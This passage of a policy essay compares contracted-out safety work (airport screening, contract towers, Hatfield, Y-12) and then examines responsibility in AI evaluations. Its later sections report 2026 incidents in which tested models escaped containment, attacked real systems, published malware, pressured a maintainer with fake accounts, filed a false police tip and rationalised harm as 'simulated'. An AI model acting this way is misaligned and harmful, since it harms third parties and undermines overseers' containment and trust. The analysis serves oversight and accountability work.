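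The experience of the regulator's staff would matter at least as much as their number. The FAA's office had only six senior engineers, and the international reviewers thought that training newer colleagues might be leaving those engineers less time for their own work. An AI regulator would compete with developers and verifiers for the same small group of people, so it would have to pay unusually well for government. It should also carry out a few complete evaluations itself every year, including some of the hardest. Good specialists are more likely to stay if they can do this work, and recent experience of it will help them spot shallow reports.

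The MAX case also suggests what access these people should have. The FAA got a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis without the assumptions behind it, so an AI regulator should get the verifier's raw results, test code and logs. Boeing changed MCAS without updating the main documents, so developers should have to tell the regulator promptly if they change a model or its safeguards after the verifier's tests. Developers should also keep an exact copy of each model the verifier tested, so that the tests can be repeated. The regulator's staff should be able to talk to the verifier's testers and the developer's engineers without going through their managers.

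Regulators would need much of this just to enforce the rules already proposed. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require officials to revoke a licence if a verifier's methods became obsolete, so the licensing office would need someone who can tell when that has happened.

Finally, the regulator needs to be able to take work back. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers to avoid delegating tasks for lack of staff. But according to Dostert, a law Congress passed in 2018 had required the FAA to delegate approvals to authorised companies unless it could show a need to keep them. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to stay competent should instead require officials to explain why a task is safe to delegate before they delegate it.

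## How contractors have performed when they run the hazardous operation themselves

Some public bodies have contracted out the dangerous operation as well as the checking. Before September 2001, private security firms searched passengers at US airports under FAA rules. Companies still run about half of US air traffic control towers. Contractors also maintained the railway track in Britain and guarded uranium for nuclear weapons at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee.

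| | Airport screening before 2001 | Contract towers | Track at Hatfield, 2000 | Guards at Y-12, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the contractor? | The airline | The FAA | Railtrack, the track's private owner | The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) |
| Who paid it? | The airline | The FAA, with a share from some airports | Railtrack | The NNSA |
| Who received the findings? | The FAA, from its own tests | The FAA, from controllers' reports and its own evaluations | Railtrack | The NNSA, largely from the contractors' assessments of themselves |
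| Who could dismiss it? | The airline | The FAA | Railtrack | The NNSA |

The towers and Y-12 operated under nearly the same arrangement, in which a federal agency chose the contractor, paid it and could dismiss it. Yet the towers have a good safety record, while Y-12 had one of the most embarrassing security failures in the history of the US nuclear weapons programme.

### Airport screening

From 1973 the FAA required airlines to screen passengers and their hand luggage, and most airlines hired security firms to do it. By 2000 almost 100 firms employed about 18,000 screeners, who checked more than two million people a day. *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, was published more than a year before the September 11 attacks and describes a screening system with serious problems.

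Screener turnover averaged 126% a year at 19 large airports and reached 416% in St. Louis. One airport trained 993 screeners in about a year and had 142 of them left at the end. Many firms paid new screeners $6 an hour or less. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25, while a fast-food restaurant there started people at $7.

The FAA knew screeners were missing weapons, because its agents regularly tried to carry guns and other test objects through checkpoints. Screeners missed 13% of the objects in 1978, a rate the FAA and the airlines considered alarming, and 20% in 1987. The FAA kept the results secret from 1997 but admitted they were unsatisfactory.

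Airlines had little reason to pay for better screening. Anyone who had passed one checkpoint could move freely around the secure area, so even an airline with excellent screeners was exposed to mistakes by its competitors' screeners. The FAA could fine an airline up to $11,000 for missing a standard test object. Raising pay by $2 an hour for 18,000 full-time screeners would have cost roughly $72 million a year, equal to about 6,500 maximum fines. The security firms held no FAA licence that the agency could revoke. Congress told the FAA in 1996 to start certifying them, and as of 2000 the agency expected to issue the first certificates in 2002.

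The FAA also reported progress while screeners were getting worse. It tested them with ordinary objects, such as guns, and with simulated bombs, which were harder to spot, then combined the results into a single score. Between 1998 and 1999 screeners got worse at finding both, but the combined score rose because agents used the ordinary objects in a larger share of the tests. Suppose, as a made-up example, that screeners find 80% of the guns and 40% of the bombs, and agents test each equally often. The combined score is 60%. If the rates fall to 78% and 38% but four-fifths of the tests now use guns, the score rises to 70%.

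Contractors did better in some other countries. GAO visited Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where security companies commonly supplied the screeners but answered to the government or the airport. Most of these countries also paid screeners more and trained them for longer. None had turnover much above 50% a year, and one had less than 5%. In a joint test the FAA ran with one of the countries, that country's screeners found more than twice as many objects as American screeners did. GAO couldn't tell which differences mattered. The countries also weren't a random sample, because the FAA and the industry had recommended them as good examples.

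After the attacks, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which put federal employees at most checkpoints. About one in five screeners left in the year to September 2006, according to AviationPros' *Bonuses Don't Cut Turnover for TSA* (2006). That was one of the highest rates in the US government, but far below 126%. The drop can't be credited to federal employment alone, because the rules, the training and the source of the money changed at the same time.

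A few airports kept private screeners, which allows a better comparison. The TSA chooses and oversees the contractors. Their screeners follow federal procedures, meet the same hiring and training standards as federal screeners, and must receive at least the same pay and benefits. GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) compared the 16 airports then in the programme with other airports of similar size. The private screeners usually did better on annual recertification tests, but in most cases they did worse in covert evaluations of how screeners instruct and deal with passengers. They were above average about half the time at spotting fake weapons that software adds to X-ray images.

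GAO warned that the type of traveller and the layout of the checkpoint also affect these scores, so it couldn't attribute the differences to the employer. The government keeps the detailed results secret. The TSA commissioned another study, but GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2015) found that the study drew conclusions about all the airports even though data were missing for many of them. The TSA estimated that airports with private screeners would cost 3% more to run in 2011. The evidence is too weak to show that the two groups perform equally well, but nobody has found a gap nearly as large as the one between American and foreign screeners in 2000.

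In 2026 the Trump administration tried to give contractors a larger role in airport screening. Its Gold+ programme would have let them manage the equipment as well as the staff. The screeners' union objected that contract workers would earn less and that the government would lose control of sensitive technology, according to NPR's *TSA's new 'Gold+' program looks to increase private security screening at airports* (2026). The TSA dropped Gold+ on 24 August without explaining exactly why, but 20 airports still use private screeners. Afar's *TSA's Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled* points out that these airports have a clear advantage when Congress fails to fund the government. Federal screeners go unpaid, and many stopped coming to work during recent shutdowns, while contractors kept paying their staff, who continued to come in.

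### Contract control towers

The FAA began contracting out control towers in 1982, starting with five low-traffic towers that had closed because of a controllers' strike. The companies employ the controllers, and the FAA certifies them. Most of the controllers used to work for the FAA or the military. In *Contract Towers Continue to Provide Cost-Effective and Safe Air Traffic Services* (2012), the Transportation Department's inspector general compared 30 randomly selected contract towers with 30 FAA towers that handled about as many aircraft an hour. The contract towers cost an average of $537,000 a year, compared with $2.025 million for the FAA towers. The FAA towers had an average of 16 air traffic staff, compared with six at the contract towers, and paid their controllers more.

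The contract towers also reported fewer safety incidents, but controllers report these incidents themselves and may not report all of them. The last column below therefore shows the share of incidents that contract towers would have reported if their true incident rate equaled that of the FAA towers and the FAA towers reported every incident.

| Incidents per million operations, fiscal year 2010 | 240 contract towers | 92 FAA towers | Share reported if true rates were equal |
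|---|---|---|---|
| Controller let an aircraft get too close to another aircraft, terrain or an obstacle | 1.24 | 4.54 | 27% |
| Controller let an aircraft into a colleague's airspace without approval | 0.83 | 3.06 | 27% |
| Aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway without authorisation | 11.55 | 24.01 | 48% |

Contract towers probably failed to report some incidents. When the FAA evaluated 17 of them, about 30% of the controllers it interviewed didn't know the current definition of a runway incursion, the last type in the table. Reports rose sharply after the FAA raised the matter with the contractors. Contract controllers also weren't covered by the scheme that let FAA controllers report mistakes without fear of punishment. The towers may well have failed to report half of their runway incursions, but it is less plausible that they failed to report nearly three-quarters of the other incidents.

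FAA evaluators, who didn't have to rely on controllers' own reports, found 156 deficiencies at the 30 contract towers and 338 at the 30 FAA towers. But FAA towers had far more controllers, and many of the deficiencies concerned training records or individual controllers' habits, so a larger staff would be expected to have more of them. Per employee, the contract towers had slightly more deficiencies, at 0.86 compared with 0.69.

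DOT OIG (2020) repeated the comparison with 248 contract towers and 103 FAA towers, which it grouped by traffic, opening hours, types of aircraft and runway layout. Contract towers used at least 47.6% fewer resources per aircraft handled. They again had fewer safety events, but the inspector general didn't consider the difference meaningful because such events were so rare at all the towers. Contractors therefore appear to run small towers about as safely as the FAA does, for much less money.

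The main weakness of the FAA's contract towers is staffing. In 2012 the inspector general found that nobody in the FAA's contracting office had checked whether contractors worked the hours they billed. AIN's *DOT Audit Finds Contract Tower Staffing Shortfall Despite FAA Initiatives* (2026) reports that the FAA still hadn't resumed audits of timesheets, and that contract towers were 276 controllers short in April 2025, or about 18%. Between February and May 2025, towers suspended service 334 times for lack of staff. The FAA could reduce the contractors' pay for 269 of these closures, by a total of about $175,000, or around $650 per closure.

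A larger penalty might not help much, because the FAA competes with its contractors for controllers. One company lost 35% of its controllers in 2024 to the FAA and the Defense Department. Tower closures also don't appear in the comparison of incidents, since a closed tower has no controllers to make or report a mistake. Pilots can still use many small airports without a tower, but they lose the protection the government is paying for.

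The FAA announced in May that it would take back some of the busier contract towers, starting with Bozeman in Montana and Mesa Gateway in Arizona (FAA, 2026). Qualified contract controllers would move to the FAA with their towers. Bozeman had a record 2.8 million passengers in 2025, and a letter quoted by Explore Big Sky warned that its tower's "insufficient and inconsistent staffing levels" threatened safety. The transition could take up to 44 months. In the meantime, the FAA is requiring at least two controllers per shift at a number of contract towers, which should create about 40 jobs, according to AAAE's *USCTA Alert*.

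### The track at Hatfield

On 17 October 2000 a train derailed at Hatfield, north of London. The accident killed four people and injured 70, according to the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002). Railtrack had owned the track since the government privatised the railway, and the engineering company Balfour Beatty maintained this stretch under contract.

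A rail had broken into more than 300 pieces. BreakingNews.ie reported early findings from the Health and Safety Executive, the safety regulator, that the repeated pressure of train wheels had already cracked the rail at or near its surface. The rail had been inspected by eye in the week before the accident, and there were already proposals to replace it. Railtrack used ultrasound to look for defects, but the method didn't seem to have been developed for this kind of crack.

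According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report*, the rail industry's own inquiry found evidence that Railtrack had known about cracks in the lines two years before the Hatfield crash. The company seems to have lacked the expertise to judge how dangerous they were. Wikipedia's article *Hatfield rail crash* explains that Railtrack had passed British Rail's engineering knowledge to its contractors. It still had thorough written maintenance procedures, which might have prevented the accident if people had followed them properly.

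After the Hatfield derailment, trains had to slow down across much of the network because Railtrack did not know which of its rails had dangerous cracks. If it had known, it could have slowed trains only on those rails.

According to Engineering X's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield rail crash*, the regulator found that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty's work. Either company might have prevented the accident by doing its own job well. A court fined Balfour Beatty £10 million, later reduced to £7.5 million, and fined Network Rail, which had by then replaced Railtrack, £3.5 million.

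In May 2002, before Network Rail took over, another derailment killed seven people at Potters Bar, on track maintained by the contractor Jarvis. Jarvis suggested sabotage, but The Independent reported that the safety regulator found no evidence of it and blamed the poor condition of the points, the movable rails that send trains from one track to another.

Network Rail later brought track maintenance in-house, but in February 2007 a train derailed at Grayrigg in north-west England because of another problem with points. SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* reports that Network Rail had missed an inspection and had "an incomplete understanding" of how to design, maintain and inspect a part that holds the movable rails in position. Employing the maintenance staff directly hadn't automatically given the company the engineering knowledge it needed, even five years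 after Potters Bar.

### The intrusion at Y-12

Y-12 processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons, and its planned security budget for 2012 was about $150 million. Early on 28 July that year, three activists cut through three fences and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outside and hammered on the wall. Guards who noticed the hammering thought it was maintenance work.

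The Energy Department inspector general's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes a series of security failures when activists broke into the site. One guard turned off an alarm without looking outside. Another, who was using a camera that picked up the activists, didn't notice them. A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. The first guard to drive to the scene told investigators that he didn't see the activists until they came up to his vehicle and surrendered.

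The NNSA, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had divided security between two contractors. One ran the site, including its cameras and alarms, and the other supplied the guards. The guard contractor raised many concerns about a project to install new security equipment, but the site contractor's project manager decided that many of them could wait.

Federal officials at Y-12 received a list of broken equipment every day. They told the inspector general that they could no longer make the contractor repair it, because the NNSA had adopted a system called contractor assurance, in which contractors largely monitored themselves. If the contractor had identified a fault and arranged a temporary substitute, such as sending a guard to look when an alarm went off, the officials believed they couldn't intervene. One of them had also been told to evaluate only whether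 contractors accomplished the mission, not how they did their work.

The site office based its quarterly reports to NNSA headquarters on the contractors' self-assessments, and headquarters used those reports to rate the contractors. The ratings were high, and senior officials considered Y-12 one of their best sites. Unlike the FAA's engineers with MCAS, the officials at Y-12 had the information but thought they had no authority to act on it. Nobody had worked out how the faults together affected the site's security.

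The government was cutting costs too. In December 2011 the NNSA told the site to plan for a smaller security budget, and the guards' employer responded by ending nightly patrols inside the site. It also planned to cut 70 jobs. Some officials said the government had earlier left out an extra barrier around the uranium building to save money. A public guard force with the same budget might have made similar cuts.

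In 2005 the inspector general had already found problems with the contractors' own records. Guards in Oak Ridge spent about 40% less time on refresher combat training than their training plan required, but the records showed the planned hours as completed. A month after the intrusion, an inspector found a copy of a test in a guard company's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. According to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012), many employees had received the questions and answers. The inspector general found no evidence that the company intended to cheat, but doubted the contractors who testified that nobody had cheated.

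After the intrusion, Y-12 began repairing all its critical equipment and reclassified the cameras as critical within 24 hours. The NNSA put the guards under the contractor that ran the site, making one company responsible for both the guards and the alarms, and told that company to explain why it should keep its contract. The guard who had met the activists lost his job. *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, by the watchdog group POGO, argues that he took the blame for failures much higher up. The inspector general criticised him for letting the activists walk around and take things from their backpacks, but he was not responsible for the broken camera or the system that let it stay broken.

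### What disasters leave out

Hatfield and Y-12 are well known because something went wrong there, so they are poor evidence of how often contractors fail. Suppose companies run 150 hazardous sites, public agencies run 50, and every site has a 1% chance of a disaster each year. Over ten years, the companies' sites will have about 15 disasters and the public ones about five. Someone who read only the accident reports might think contractors were three times as dangerous, although the risk at each site is the same. The problem is even worse for nuclear weapons sites, because contractors run nearly all of them and so almost any serious failure will happen under a contractor.

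Investigators also find more faults after a disaster because they look much harder. At Y-12 they discovered that guards were using mobile phones instead of encrypted radios and often didn't know which equipment was broken. Other sites may have the same faults but no intrusions, so one would have to inspect them just as thoroughly to know whether the faults made an intrusion more likely. NNSA officials told the inspector general that similar sites usually repaired critical equipment within 24 hours, but the inspector general had no time to verify this.

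The inspector general's comparison of towers helps balance evidence from accidents because it covers hundreds of ordinary towers, including all those where nothing had happened. A history of contract towers based only on accidents would leave out almost all of their work. But fatal collisions are much rarer than the incidents in the table, so the comparison can't rule out a small difference in the risk of one. The FAA also mostly gives contractors its quieter towers, so their record provides little evidence of how a company would manage a major airport.

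The case against the old airport screeners rests on tests and employment records that GAO published before September 2001, so it doesn't depend on a disaster either.

### Does it matter whether the operator is public?

Whether the operator was public or private explains little about performance in these cases. Private screeners did badly when airlines paid them and roughly as well as federal screeners when the TSA paid. Contractors performed as well as the FAA at small air traffic control towers, and Network Rail's own staff missed an inspection at Grayrigg.

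Hart and colleagues' prediction that contractors will cut quality where a contract can't specify it fits Y-12 quite well, because alert guards and careless guards produce the same result on a night without intruders. The prediction doesn't fully explain airport screening, where the FAA measured quality for more than 20 years and the results were bad. Measurement helps only if somebody with the power to fix the problem has a reason to do it, and the people who could have raised screeners' wages had little to lose by ignoring the results.

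Outside evaluators of AI models face the same problem as Y-12 when they run dangerous tests, such as giving a model hacking tools inside a closed network. If the model doesn't try to get out, the test won't show whether the network could have contained it. Whoever oversees the evaluator should therefore try to break out of the network themselves.

A contractor's pay seems to affect its performance mainly through its opportunities to save money. Before 2001, airport security firms could hire almost anyone who would work for close to the minimum wage. The TSA's contractors can't, because the law sets minimum pay and benefits. Tower companies have to use certified controllers and base their salaries on Department of Labor rates. They can still save by employing fewer people, and most of the towers' problems have been with staffing. Bonuses for good performance are less reliable when the contractor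 supplies the evidence or the agency doesn't enforce the terms. In 2006 the Energy Department's inspector general found that Y-12's main contractor had received $525,000 for completing three security upgrades, although two were late.

In the cases that turned out better, a public agency also does the same work alongside the contractors. The FAA runs towers and the TSA runs checkpoints, so each agency has staff who understand the job and can compare its own results with the contractors'. Both agencies can also take the work back, as the FAA is doing in Bozeman. Railtrack, by contrast, had handed over its engineering knowledge to the companies it was supposed to supervise. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of this knowledge from that of pay, and Y-12 shows that informed officials also need the authority to intervene.

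Keeping some of the work in public hands costs money. At 2010 prices, the FAA would have spent about $15 million more a year to run ten contract towers itself, about a tenth of the $138 million it requested for the whole contract programme in 2013. That seems a reasonable price for an agency that would otherwise have no experience of the work. The FAA already runs many towers, so it doesn't need to take back contract towers to get that experience.

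## Who is responsible when an outside body runs an AI system

The work of an AI test can be divided even further than security was at Y-12. An evaluator that runs a capable model with its safeguards off is both an operator and a verifier, and it may depend on other organisations for the model, the simulated network and the computers.

In a typical test, the model stays on the developer's computers. The evaluator sends it a task, the model replies with commands, and a separate machine in the test environment carries them out. The developer can stop the test by cutting off access to the model, and the evaluator can stop it by shutting down that machine.

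| | Contain the model | Stop it | Report harm | Tell those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Decides who may run it without safeguards | Can cut off access | Can check whether the model did the same elsewhere | Can do so if it has the records |
| Evaluator | Decides on internet access and writes the instructions | Can end the run | Has the record of what the model did | Usually knows first whom the model reached |
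| Supplier of the test environment | Controls what the simulated network connects to | Can withdraw a faulty environment | Can warn its other clients | Needs its clients' records |
| Host of the computers | Can block outgoing traffic | Can shut down the machines | Has the network logs | May know who was reached, but not what happened |
| Regulator | Can set minimum requirements | Needs a legal power to order a halt | Can collect reports and warn others | Can order someone to do it |

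A developer and an outside evaluator can each act, but the law rarely settles which of them must. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but does not require this of outside evaluators. In October 2026, three US federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices cover containment, shutdown and reporting, and apply to organisations that train or evaluate powerful AI agents. A developer and an evaluator involved in the same test still have to agree on which of them will act.

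### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test of hacking ability in its own research environment, which made it both evaluator and host. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models searched simulated networks for a protected piece of data. In ten runs, a model went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

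AISI was responsible for containing the models. It deliberately gave them internet access, which a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as trusted testers are allowed to do. It didn't instruct the models to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

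Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises the report but asks why AISI was running such a test without better monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The question is fair, because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests within two days.

AISI's security team saw unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour behind it had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. Anthropic could have cut off access to Mythos 5, but it wasn't watching closely either. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier work on monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

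Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI also notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with the company to notify the users the model had contacted.

Anthropic accepted its share of the blame more slowly. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely. By the end of August it was describing a security failure and two faults in the model, a tendency to reason toward convenient conclusions and a willingness to do harm to finish a task. In October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a full study of the nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds.

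So AISI was responsible for the test environment and Anthropic for the model. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and Anthropic now holds that Claude should behave well even when other protections fail. As at Hatfield, either organisation might have prevented the incident by doing its own part properly.

AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests for about two months. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. When iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour.

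AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and nobody outside the government could make it do any of this. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told The Indian Express that AISI had caught the behaviour and "stopped it quickly". A minister can hold AISI to account, but also has a reason to defend it. AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

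### A faulty environment that two developers used

Responsibility was harder to assign in incidents that Anthropic disclosed five days before AISI's report. Anthropic had been testing Claude in simulated networks built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic's instructions wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six runs, Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. In one of these incidents, it published malicious software, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

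Either company could have found the open connection by checking before the tests began, but neither did. The six runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, so someone who read a small sample of the records would probably have missed them all.

OpenAI had a similar incident with Irregular. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' incidents to the same issue in one test scenario. A developer looking only at its own records couldn't have known that another company had the same problem. The column argues that evaluators should be able to tell a client, even months later, whether its tests ran on a faulty set-up. This should take little effort if the evaluator records which configuration each run used, and it would help most when only one of the evaluator's clients notices a fault.

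Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this claim in September. Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous.

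Anthropic's first explanation put more of the blame on an environment that a contractor had built and less on the product Anthropic sells. Anthropic says it was trying to disclose the incidents quickly, and it corrected the account itself. Still, a developer has a conflict of interest when it judges how much its own model was at fault. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for an eight-week investigation by METR, which the two can extend, and has allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR. That is a big improvement on the six days METR's researchers had at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

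### Finding out late

Developers can cause similar trouble without an outside evaluator. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred Claude from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from filling in forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

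Anthropic discovered on 28 September that Claude had submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic ended the testing process that led to the tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. In its 9 October report, the company also disclosed that Claude had submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped first. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, according to Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

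| Incident | When it happened | Discovery | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub by 4 August |
| First three incidents with Irregular's environments | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, for the two organisations Anthropic could reach |
| A fourth incident with the same supplier | January | August | By September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

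Of the 81 days between the false tip and Anthropic's call to the police, 72 passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed. A rule that companies must notify people within three days of discovering an incident would have shortened the delay by only six days. It would also reward companies for not looking, since the deadline would never apply to incidents they didn't discover. Any duty to notify people therefore has to come with a duty to search the records. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, so it ran a much wider search, covering 481 million records, and reported on it in September. It found no other incident as serious.

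OpenAI ran a test internally, in an environment it believed was sealed, but its models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the AI agents, according to SC Media. OpenAI was the developer, evaluator and host, so it was clearly responsible for containing the models. Giving one organisation every duty makes clear who is accountable, but it doesn't strengthen the containment.

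METR assessed the incident afterwards and relied on OpenAI for access to staff and records. An inquiry like this can correct a company's account of an accident, but it comes too late to help people protect their systems.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Hugging Face is a weak example because it had noticed suspicious activity and could have disclosed it. The argument is much stronger for the incidents with Irregular, because the two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

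Freedman and Hadfield's remedy is to use the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers. But these verifiers would probably also have to run models with reduced safeguards, which would add more places from which a model could do harm. A government that licenses verifiers should check how they contain models, as well as whether they are independent and competent.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns duties like these before anything goes wrong, but for vehicles that can drive themselves without anyone watching the road. Such a vehicle needs government authorisation, which it can get only if it can drive safely and legally. The safety principles behind that decision must aim for vehicles at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

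Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. This entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives and must make sure the vehicle still meets the standard once it is in use. If the vehicle drives itself through a red light, the government will hold the entity responsible rather than a passenger.

On some journeys, a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over when the vehicle signals. On others, such as robotaxi rides, nobody aboard has that duty, so the Act provides for a licensed operator who must detect and respond to problems during the journey. If a robotaxi stops across a junction, for example, the operator must notice and get it moved, and the entity must find out why the software stopped the vehicle there. One company can hold both roles.

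The government can fine either body, order it to fix a problem, and suspend or withdraw its authorisation or licence. Withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to 14 years for an aggravated offence involving death or serious injury. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame.

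Most of this is not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward small pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026, under a separate permit system, and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the split between entity and operator will not have been properly tested by the end of 2026, and nobody yet knows whether the penalties work.

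### Applying the split to an AI test

In AISI's test, Anthropic would be answerable for how Mythos 5 behaved, and AISI, as the operator, would be answerable for noticing and stopping that behaviour. Neither could excuse its own failure by pointing to the other's. Replaying the test can help separate their responsibilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The instructions and internet access contributed to the incident, but the choice of model evidently mattered a great deal.

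A model's behaviour in an experiment isn't proof of what it knew or intended. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified attacks by claiming, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper reports similar results in models from other developers and advises evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it thinks it is in a simulation. Otherwise, developers could easily excuse almost any bad result.

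The Act's inspectors would also be worth copying. AISI and Anthropic both turned to METR voluntarily, and another organisation might not. An inspector with legal powers could investigate without being invited, and would have been useful in July, when Anthropic was still deciding how much of the problem came from its model.

The comparison fails on what the developer can promise. The government authorises a vehicle because it has reason to think the vehicle is safe, whereas an evaluator runs a model with its safeguards off to find out how dangerous it is. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave this badly. A model under test is more like a prototype car, which companies normally test with a safety driver ready to take over. Live monitoring that can end a run does a similar job for AI. The developer's duty would have to be narrower, such as telling the evaluator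 about every relevant fault it knows of. Anthropic had published milder examples of both of Mythos 5's faults before the incident, but an evaluator shouldn't have to find such warnings in a long public document.

The Act also has no obvious place for the supplier of a test environment. In the incidents with Irregular, Anthropic would have been both entity and operator, while Irregular would have been neither, although it had built the environment. The simplest solution is to make the operator responsible for everything it uses in a test, including machines and software it gets from others. Suppliers and hosts could then have narrower duties. A supplier would have to warn every client about a fault, and a host would have to keep its network logs and act on a request to shut down.

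Independence is the hardest part to apply to AI evaluation. A robotaxi operator can work closely with the car's manufacturer with little harm because it doesn't have to judge the manufacturer, as an evaluator must judge an AI developer. The developer now also sets the evaluator's safety rules. Since August, Anthropic has asked outside testers who run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a list of practices. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is out of bounds, and use a live monitor that ends any run that goes too far.

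These are sensible rules, and Anthropic says it follows them too. But they let a developer turn an evaluator away on safety grounds, and an outsider would struggle to tell a real concern from a pretext. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported one such decision after the July incident. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since AISI had paused its own most dangerous tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. If a regulator licensed evaluators to run hazardous tests, as happens under the Act for operators of driverless journeys, evaluators could show someone other than the company they were judging that they were safe.

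Licensing would work less well for a public evaluator. If one British department fined AISI, which is part of another, the money would stay within the government. A more meaningful penalty would be to suspend AISI's permission to run its most dangerous tests until an independent inspector was satisfied. AISI imposed a similar suspension on itself in August, but it also decided when to start again.

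## Who pays when the contractor fails: liability, immunity and insurance

Suspending an evaluator may prevent further accidents, but it doesn't compensate people who have already been hurt. For that, they need someone who is legally responsible and can afford to pay. Dividing the work between a regulator, a contractor and a client makes such a party harder to find.

### The problem of many hands

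In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson looks for a way to assign blame when a disaster has, in Bovens's phrase, many hands behind it. He thinks courts and inquiries go wrong if they blame only individuals or only organisations. Blaming only individuals may punish people who could not have prevented the disaster, or let a chief executive "take responsibility" and suffer nothing. Blaming only the organisation treats careful and careless employees alike, which gives them less reason to be careful.

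Thompson believes investigators give up too early on holding individuals responsible. Officials often plead that somebody else would have done the same. If that excused one inspector who signed a false report, it would also excuse each colleague who might have signed it instead, and nobody would be responsible. Executives also plead that they didn't know about the particular mistake. Thompson rejects this if they should have expected mistakes of that kind, for instance because their staff had strong reasons to finish quickly.

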